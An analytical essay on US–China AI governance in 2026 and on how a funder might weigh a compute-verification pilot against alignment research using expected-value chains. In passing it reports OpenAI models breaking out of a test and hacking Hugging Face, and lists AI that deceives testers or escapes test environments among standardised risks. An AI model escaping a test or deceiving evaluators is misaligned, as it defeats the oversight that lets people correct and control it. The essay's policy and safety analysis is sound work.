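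The governments were much slower. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that they held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks. Beijing announced this as a formal result of the summit, but Washington issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

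China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, argues that joint research grew stronger in 2025 while cooperation on policy collapsed. Li sees this as a sign of resilience, since private foundations paid for the dialogues and no president could cancel them. It is also evidence against the idea that research brings governments together, because joint research grew for over a year while policy cooperation declined. Li's explanation is that the Americans who attend the dialogues and those who advise Congress on China work in largely separate professional circles. For instance, there is no procedure for bringing the glossary's definitions into the work of the US standards agency. Chinese participants are closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but makes Western colleagues wonder whether they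 speak for themselves.

The change in May may have had causes other than research. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, frightened American officials into talking. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times think Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. The first explanation fits the timing better, and it fits the view of Plan A's supporters that scares create political opportunities.

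### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It warned that AI might soon automate AI research faster than people could understand or control the results, and that no company or country could safely slow down alone. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

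More than 1,200 people had signed the letter by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. A copy of the list made on the first day has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). About three quarters came from Anthropic and OpenAI. By August 4, more than 1,300 people had signed, and at least one member of Congress supported the letter (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*).

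The signatories agreed on little beyond the request itself. David Clyde of OpenAI wrote that he was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future, while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, objected that many proposals for a pause would give a few people control of AI. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted to know what the "ability to deliberately pace" AI meant.

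They also disagreed about who should act. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would prefer the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive.

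The letter is therefore strong evidence that people inside the companies want the option of a slowdown, but only weak evidence that they would accept any particular one. A signatory who wants to keep America's lead and one who wants to negotiate a slowdown soon could easily disagree about whether to support an actual treaty.

The letter's momentum came from recent events rather than research. It appeared soon after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the new interest in pacing to the summer's leaps in AI abilities. Researchers may have influenced what the employees asked for, though. Asking for tools made sense only if the employees thought such tools were possible, and by 2026 several groups had published designs.

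The letter could itself make a deal more likely. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, commented that coordination becomes possible once people in both countries and all the companies can see that the others also want to slow down. If he is right, a public list of names might raise *p*, the chance of a political window, more than another prototype would. But the four companies with the most signatures were all American, so Chinese leaders could learn about only one side from the list.

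### Washington in September, Shenzhen in November

Before President Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, urged the two governments to discuss pacing and have their presidents issue a joint statement on it. The White House announced smaller steps: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November, and a "communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

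President Trump ruled out a slowdown, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", that it led China by at least a year, and that China wanted to stop American progress, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He is refusing a deal because he thinks his country is winning, not because compliance would be hard to check, so better verification tools, such as an improved network tap, would not change his mind.

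Researchers' best claim to some credit for the summit is the incident channel. A group of them had already published a design, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, based on experience with nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and public health. They proposed a voluntary link between the two countries alone, limited to technical information about incidents, with routine messages to keep it working between emergencies. The governments' channel resembles this in outline, but hotlines between nuclear powers go back to 1963, and officials could easily have thought of one themselves. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials announced their plans for the line before the presidents met, and that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

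The two sides most need help with the details. Neither government explained what would count as an incident or which agency would use the channel, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, which relied on the Russian broadcaster RT. The governments may also have little information to send. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* notes that no US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and in China the experts who understand the models best often work at institutes that cannot demand access to them. Researchers could draft a shared definition of an incident and a standard report form at little cost, and both would be useful even without a treaty.

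Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on television that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* adds that the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips three days before the meeting.

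China's official news agency described the talks more broadly, saying that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which operations count as major, how closely a person must be involved, or how anyone would monitor compliance.

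The Shenzhen understanding has a precedent from 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says this did not amount to a formal agreement. If Bessent's account is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding covers many more weapons. Like the ban on biological weapons, it would depend entirely on each side's willingness to keep it. It also does not restrict AI development, so it is only weak evidence that either government would accept limits on training.

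### What scientists from both countries have agreed

Scientists from the two countries have agreed on far more than their governments have. In July 2026, Singapore published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), based on a meeting it had hosted in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, up from 88 people from 11 countries the year before. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, all speaking for themselves rather than their employers.

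The document calls for better tests of models that can detect when they are being tested, better ways to oversee AI that does AI research, and more work to prepare society for failures. It describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". Its section on verification is about checking that an AI system works as its designers specified, not about verifying treaties. The document is therefore better evidence of agreement on predictable safety work than of agreement on a deal. It also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods need stronger incentives. Governments and companies, not researchers, would have to provide those incentives.

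The Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) on November 24. Its twelve authors include Chinese and Western scholars. According to the abstract, the paper draws on lessons from past cooperation to assess what the two countries could realistically check. It first considers how to turn a broad aim into a claim that can be tested. For example, "develop AI responsibly" is too vague to verify, but "these chips did not train a new model in March" is specific enough to test.

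The paper then presents verification based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure as three complementary approaches. It also discusses how the two countries could do the research in a way that both trust. This could be the paper's most useful contribution, given Beijing's reasons to distrust American devices.

The researchers conclude that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both sides would accept will take more research, more testing and discussions with officials and companies. They hope to prepare for more capable AI, which may call for more ambitious measures. Although no president has asked for their advice, they are at roughly the stage the Geneva experts had reached before testing their network.

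The paper came out five days after the Shenzhen meeting, so it cannot have influenced what happened there, although its authors may have talked to officials earlier. Sören Mindermann and Saad Siddiqui worked on this paper, on the Singapore Consensus and on Bucknall and colleagues' study of where rivals could cooperate. Because the three documents share authors, they are not independent signs that the two countries are moving closer.

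### Two rival groups of countries

The governments were building separate institutions while the scientists were agreeing. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes two. In June the United States held a summit for Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and signed a joint statement on AI with 34 other countries. In July China held a conference in Shanghai, where 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. The United States took part only at working level in the United Nations' first global dialogue on AI.

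Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private discussion among officials and experts. Several participants feared the two groups would harden the division, and some thought the United States and China might adopt different standards for AI agents. Participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would need to see human-level AI before taking catastrophic risk seriously, or whether recent American models had already begun to change their minds.

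Some evidence supports the more hopeful view. The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* reports that a Chinese standards committee now lists AI that improves itself, deceives its testers or escapes from a test environment among the risks that developers should guard against. Chinese and Western scientists had jointly warned about some of these dangers at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, so research may have helped to put them on the list. But the committee's framework is guidance, and it does not give outside inspectors the right to watch a model being trained.

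The rival groups could still reach a deal. The United States and the Soviet Union each led an alliance when they signed the test ban. But a government that is recruiting allies for a competition will find it harder to justify agreeing to slow down, and it may worry that a treaty would drive some allies away.

### What 2026 does to the odds

The AI Futures Project puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5–20%. A funder who put it at 10% at the start of 2026, or odds of 1 to 9, would update that estimate by judging how much more likely the year's events would be in a world heading for a deal than in one that is not.

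Official talks, an incident channel and the employees' letter are all things one would expect to see before a deal, but they could easily happen without one. Suppose they are twice as likely if a deal is coming. Trump's refusal to slow down, the tighter chip controls and the rival groups of countries point the other way. Suppose they are only 0.6 times as likely if a deal is coming. Multiplying the odds by both gives

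1/9 × 2 × 0.6 = 1.2/9

which is a chance of about 12%. The two multipliers are guesses. With 1.5 and 0.5 the chance would fall to about 8%, and with 3 and 0.8 it would rise to 21%. A small increase seems the most reasonable reading, because the hopeful events cost the two governments almost nothing and a slowdown would cost them a great deal. Kokotajlo's own increase in August, from 15% to 18%, was of similar size, and he made it before Trump ruled out brakes.

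Research accounts for only a small part of those two points. New models and a frightening accident did the most to create the demand for talks. Researchers probably helped to shape the incident channel, gave the two sides some common language for the risks, and made a request for pacing tools sound practical. If that work produced between a tenth and a quarter of the increase, research has raised the chance of a deal by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. That would be the effect of a whole field over several years, so any one grant's share is far smaller.

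This estimate leaves out what the research would do if leaders came to want a deal, which was its main contribution in 1988. That contribution cannot be seen before then, but a funder can watch for earlier signs. The official dialogue might adopt researchers' definition of an AI incident, or discuss one of the checkable claims in the joint paper. The clearest sign would be a new version of the 1988 experiment, with American and Chinese engineers testing the same monitoring equipment on each other's chips.

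## A worked comparison of two grants

A funder that has $10 million and is unsure whether to fund verification or alignment can put numbers into both probability chains. Suppose one team wants to spend two years piloting a device that shows whether a data centre is training new models, and another wants to develop better training methods for AI. The funder would estimate how much giving $10 million to each team would lower the chance of an AI takeover. This compares the grants only on expected value, and a funder that is cautious about its track record would weigh the results differently.

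### Numbers for both chains

The pilot's value is p × (q₁ − q₀) × H, as before. Its middle term, the rise in the chance of a working deal once governments want one, is easier to estimate in four parts:

q₁ − q₀ = s × t × u × g

The alignment grant's value is r × a × e × h. Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier events in its chain having happened.

| Input | Value | Published or assumed |
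|---|---|---|
| p: governments seek a deal | 20% | Assumed |
| s: the device withstands a hostile test | 40% | Assumed |
| t: it is ready before AI automates AI research | 50% | Derived from Kokotajlo's published median |
| u: both governments accept it, and would not have had one as good anyway | 25% | Assumed |
| g: the rise in the chance of a working deal if all this holds | 10 percentage points | Assumed |
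| H: the cut in takeover risk from a working deal | 37 percentage points | Derived from Lifland's published estimates |
| r: the team finds something useful that nobody else would have found in time | 30% | Assumed |
| a: developers adopt it | 50% | Assumed |
| e: it works in the systems that are actually dangerous | 20% | Assumed |
| h: the cut in takeover risk if it does | 1 percentage point | Assumed |

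The results are

pilot: 0.2 × (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.1) × 0.37 = 0.00037

alignment: 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0003

The pilot has a 3.7 in 10,000 chance of preventing a takeover, and the alignment grant has a 3.0 in 10,000 chance. The difference is small, given that eight of the ten inputs to the calculation are guesses.

Lifland's estimates allow a rough check on the alignment figure. By those estimates, safety researchers would do 5,000 times as much work under Plan A as in an all-out race, and the chance of avoiding a takeover would be 47 percentage points higher. If research explained the whole difference, each doubling of it would cut the risk by about 3.8 points, and 1% more research would cut it by 5.5 chances in 10,000. The alignment grant's estimated 3.0 chances in 10,000 would then require about half a percent more research. That is believable for $10 million, which is around 1%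 of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year. But the slower pace under Plan A also reduces the risk in other ways, so this check is probably too favorable to the grant.

The 5–20% that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report for Plan A is the chance of a deal, not p. Suppose that, without the pilot, governments that wanted a deal would reach a working deal half the time. A p of 20% would then mean a 10% chance of a deal, near the middle of the published range. A funder who entered that 10% as p would cut the pilot's estimated value to about 1.9 chances in 10,000, and that mistake alone would lead them to fund alignment instead.

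To match the alignment grant, the pilot has to raise the overall chance of a working deal by

0.0003 / 0.37 = 0.0008

or 0.08 percentage points, for example from 10% to 10.08%. If governments seek a deal with a probability of 20%, the pilot must raise their chance of getting a working one by about 0.4 points. The table assumes 0.5. Nobody could observe a difference that small even after the event, so a funder has to argue about the separate inputs.

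### Changing one input at a time

The next table varies one input at a time. With q₀ at 50%, the published range of 5–20% for a deal corresponds to a p between 10% and 40%. The range for t comes from the earlier estimates for a three-year device and a one-year device.

| Input | Range tried | Grant's value, in chances per 10,000 | Ranking reverses when the input is |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 10–40% | Pilot: 1.9–7.4 | below 16% |
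| s | 20–60% | Pilot: 1.9–5.6 | below 32% |
| t | 35–71% | Pilot: 2.6–5.3 | below 41% |
| u | 10–50% | Pilot: 1.5–7.4 | below 20% |
| g | 5–20 points | Pilot: 1.9–7.4 | below 8 points |
| H | 14–50 points | Pilot: 1.4–5.0 | below 30 points |
| r | 10–50% | Alignment: 1.0–5.0 | above 37% |
| a | 25–75% | Alignment: 1.5–4.5 | above 62% |
| e | 5–40% | Alignment: 0.8–6.0 | above 25% |
| h | 0.5–2 points | Alignment: 1.5–6.0 | above 1.2 points |

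Changing any one input within its range can reverse the ranking, so the pilot's lead of 3.7 to 3.0 is no reason to prefer it. The input with the widest range is e, the chance that today's methods work in dangerous systems, so the "predictable" grant is at least as hard to value as the long shot.

The range for H comes from disagreement among *AI 2040*'s authors. Hamamoto reports that their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover in a race run from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt). If a race and a short delay by the leading company were equally likely without a deal, H would be about 14 points on Greenblatt's figures and 50 or more on Kokotajlo's.

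Changing one input at a time misses the links between inputs. Someone who shares Greenblatt's optimism about short delays should lower H and probably also raise e or h, because safety work done in those months would achieve more. Both changes favour alignment. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard should raise H and lower e and h.

Some of these inputs will stay unknown until a crisis comes, but a funder can pay to find out s, the chance that the device withstands a hostile test.

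### A $1 million test

Suppose the team first spends $1 million on a small prototype, which it would need anyway, and lets independent engineers try to defeat it. If the device fails, the remaining $9 million goes to alignment research, where it is worth about 2.7 chances in 10,000. If it passes, the pilot continues, and its value rises from 3.7 to 3.7 / 0.4, or 9.25, because s is no longer in doubt. The plan as a whole is worth

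0.4 × 9.25 + 0.6 × 2.7 = 5.3

chances in 10,000. That is about 44% more than committing all the money to the pilot at the start, and 77% more than giving it all to alignment.

The pilot's full cost is $10 million, but the funder expects to spend only $1 million + 0.4 × $9 million, or $4.6 million, on it and can put the rest to good use elsewhere. With the test, the pilot therefore beats alignment whenever p is above about 7.5%, rather than only when p is above 16%.

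A real test would sometimes be wrong. If this one caught 80% of bad devices and wrongly failed 10% of good ones, the plan would be worth 4.7 instead of 5.3. A hired team is also less capable than a state's intelligence service, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. The test would be worthless only if the funder planned to continue regardless of the result.

For a fair comparison, the alignment grant should be staged too. Suppose an early test identified half of the 70% of such projects that would produce nothing new, and the remaining $9 million then went to another project with the same odds. The alignment grant's value would rise from 3.0 to 3.9. Staging helps the pilot more in this example because the pilot's test is more decisive.

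### When delay cancels the gain

Stopping to test takes time, and a device finished late may be useless. On the earlier assumption that AI has the same chance of automating its own research every month, with a median of two years, a six-month delay would cut the chance of finishing in time from 50% to 42%. The staged plan would still be worth 4.7.

The delay a funder can accept depends on how likely the device is to pass the test. For a device with a 40% chance of passing, a delay of about 20 months would cancel the gain from testing first. At 60% the limit is between seven and eight months, and at 80% it is less than three. A device that will almost certainly pass should go straight into development and be tested at the same time.

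The team could spend another $3 million on building while the engineers attacked the prototype. If the prototype passed, the team would have lost no time, but if it failed, only $6 million would be left for alignment. This plan would be worth 4.8, about the same as waiting six months to save the $3 million.

Paperwork can use up the time as easily as engineering can. In its call for hardware proposals, Longview Philanthropy aimed to answer a first inquiry within a month and decide on a full application within three. At that pace, two rounds between stages would take eight months, too long even for the device with a 60% chance. A funder can avoid this by approving all $10 million at the start and releasing each part automatically when the team meets a condition agreed in advance.

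### How a staged programme actually ended

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund ambitious research, has already stopped a large AI safety award partway. Its £59 million programme aims to use AI to produce systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. The programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes a first phase in which up to five teams would spend three and a half months developing full proposals. One non-profit would then receive £18 million.

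The call for that award, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), asked for much of the information needed for the calculation above. Applicants had to propose technical milestones and numerical measures, and report how well off-the-shelf tools already scored on them. They also had to forecast separately how their own work and general progress in AI would change those scores over two years. This separates the grant's impact from improvements that would have happened anyway. At least £3.6 million had to come from other funders, who would also need to be convinced.

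ARIA cancelled the award shortly before applications closed, although no team had missed a milestone. David Dalrymple, the programme's director, explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he had planned to fund would probably soon exist by default. This sharply reduced r in the formula for alignment work.

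Dalrymple had already told colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody, but he says it had not occurred to him that he could call off the selection until ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA encourages its directors to change course, and one of them still overlooked this option, so other funders have good reason to write down their stopping rules before they become attached to a project. ARIA's savings from the cancellation also don't account for the applicants' work. Applicants had been asked for 30 to 50 pages, and the first-phase teams had spent months preparing for an award that nobody received.

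### Milestones a funder could check

Hostile tests need a clear definition of failure. In its call, Longview distinguishes opponents who cheat openly from those who will cheat only if they expect to get away with it. Longview thinks no device is likely to stop the first group, but a device can deter the second. The device should therefore fail the test if the attackers run a forbidden job without leaving evidence. Breaking the device is not enough, since inspectors would see the damage.

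A schedule for the $10 million pilot might look like this:

| Stage | Money | Needed to continue | Stop and redirect the money if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–4 | $1 million | Attackers with the full design and physical access fail to hide a training run on one rack | They hide it, and can still do so after one eight-week repair |
| Months 5–12 | $3 million | The device works on several hundred chips in a busy data centre and costs less than 5% of their output | The cost stays above 15%, or a chipmaker or government is already building an equivalent |
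| Months 13–24 | $6 million | Engineers from a second country choose their own attacks, and the device withstands them | No foreign institute will take part |

The thresholds are illustrative, but an outsider could check each one. The last stage addresses u, the chance that both governments would accept the device, which a purely technical test does not address. A refusal to take part could result from a temporary quarrel, so the funder might allow a few months for a second invitation before stopping.

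The funder should choose and pay the attackers, because the pilot team would have an interest in picking weak ones. ARIA now does something similar for cybersecurity projects. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and one central partner tries to break what each team builds. Longview suggested three formats: a dedicated team, a closed competition for vetted experts with generous time and resources, or an open contest. A closed competition seems best for the first stage, because it lets more than one group make a serious attempt without making every weakness public.

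An alignment grant needs equivalent rules, or the funder would be holding the long shot to a stricter standard. An outside tester could measure the new method on situations the team has never seen, and the funder could stop the grant if the improvement disappears or if an AI company publishes an equally good method.

### How funders choose what to try

Somebody must first select the pilot from many proposals that will probably fail. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises donors on grants concerned with humanity's long-term survival, uses a procedure called the S-process. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how valuable another dollar would be at each level of funding. Recommenders and donors can then simulate what would happen if a given recommender controlled the money, discuss the results and adjust their curves. The fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations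 announcement* explains that the design favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them like. Donors can still make grants that the process did not endorse.

How recommenders' views are combined can decide whether a long shot gets funded. Suppose three recommenders score the first dollar to a verification pilot at 9, 1 and 1, and the first dollar to an alignment project at 4, 4 and 4. If the money follows the average score, the alignment project wins, 4 to 3.7. If each recommender directs a third of the money instead, the first can fund the pilot without the others' agreement until the next dollar to it scores below 4, and then switch to the alignment project.

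ARIA relies more on one director's judgement. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that a programme must pass the agency's tests, which are that it should change what people think is possible, have the potential to bring very large social and economic returns, and be unlikely to happen without ARIA. The last test is again counterfactual impact, and Dalrymple's cancelled award no longer passed it.

A small grant can fund a project whose failure would be nearly as useful as its success. Manifund (2026), a website where donors fund public proposals, lists one from a postdoctoral researcher in Paris who works on zero-knowledge proofs of facts about AI training, such as the amount of computing used. The researcher asked for about $8,000 a month for 4 to 12 months, and a grantmaker approved the request. In the proposal, the researcher says the project would most likely fail because no method is both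 secure and affordable. In that case, the researcher expects to map the tradeoff between cost and security, and perhaps to prove that some combinations are impossible.

Suppose a $10 million pilot had set aside $2 million for such proofs, and the study had a 30% chance of showing in time that they would never be affordable. The expected saving would be $600,000, more than six times the study's maximum cost of $96,000. The saving depends on a clear negative result, because if the researcher merely failed to find an affordable method, another team might still find one. An experimental AI review on the site praised the proposal because even a failure would be informative, but criticized it for having too few concrete milestones, which would make these two outcomes harder to tell apart.

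### What published models leave out

Published models of AI safety grants can help with parts of the alignment chain. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. For each participant it adds up, over 60 years,

labour × scientist-equivalence × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI

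and then subtracts what the participant would have done without the programme. This is a careful treatment of how much research a grant produces, but it stops short of how much that research lowers the risk of a takeover.

A low chance of success would mean a smaller multiplier in such a model, so research with a 1% chance of being extremely relevant would score the same as research certain to be a hundredth as relevant. That is correct for expected value, but the final figure doesn't show which kind of project it describes. The formula also has no term for whether governments will want the result, so anyone applying it to verification would have to include p in "relevance", where readers could easily miss it.

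Rethink Priorities argues for comparing individual projects, each with its own risk profile, timing and diminishing returns, because an average for a whole cause can hide a good project or go out of date. On this view, a funder should not assign the same p and g to every verification grant. An inspection manual and a tamper-proof chip enclosure need different political conditions and take different amounts of time.

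### Two corrections to the estimates

A project's supporters tend to be optimistic at every step, and multiplying their estimates compounds the error. Suppose all five guesses about the pilot before H are 1.25 times too high, and so are all four about alignment. Dividing by 1.25⁵ leaves the pilot with 1.21 chances in 10,000, and dividing by 1.25⁴ leaves alignment with 1.23. The same modest optimism about both projects reverses their ranking because the pilot's chain is longer.

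One correction is to have people with no stake in either grant estimate each input before they see the total, then check the total against a broader estimate. The pilot supposedly makes a working deal 0.1 percentage points more likely. The earlier rough estimate for the whole field over several years was 0.2 to 0.5 points. That estimate excluded help that would arrive only once leaders wanted a deal, and providing such help is the pilot's main purpose. Even so, it would be remarkable for a single $10 million grant to achieve between a fifth and half as much as the field, so a funder should probably lower g or u.

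Choosing the highest of many estimates causes a separate error, known as the optimizer's curse. If a funder assesses 20 equally good projects and its estimates are typically off by a factor of two in either direction, the project that looks best will typically look more than three times as good as it is. Procedures that favour the most enthusiastic recommender are especially prone to this error, because the recommender may be enthusiastic only because they have overestimated the project.

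The standard remedy is to move each estimate towards the value of a typical grant, and to move it further when the evidence is weak:

corrected value = typical value × (estimate / typical value)ᵏ

Here k runs from 0, if the estimate is worthless, to 1, if it is exact. Suppose a typical $10 million grant is worth 1 chance in 10,000. With k at 0.25 for the pilot and 0.5 for alignment, the corrected values are 1.4 and 1.7 chances in 10,000, so alignment is ahead. With k at 0.25 for both, they are 1.4 and 1.3, so the pilot is ahead. A funder should not assume that the alignment estimate deserves the higher k, since tests on current models provide little evidence about e.

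If the prototype passes its $1 million test, the pilot's estimate rises to 9.25. Even if k stays at 0.25, the pilot's corrected value is just over 1.7, about the same as the alignment grant's at the more generous k. If the test makes the funder trust the pilot's estimate any more, k rises and the pilot comes out ahead.
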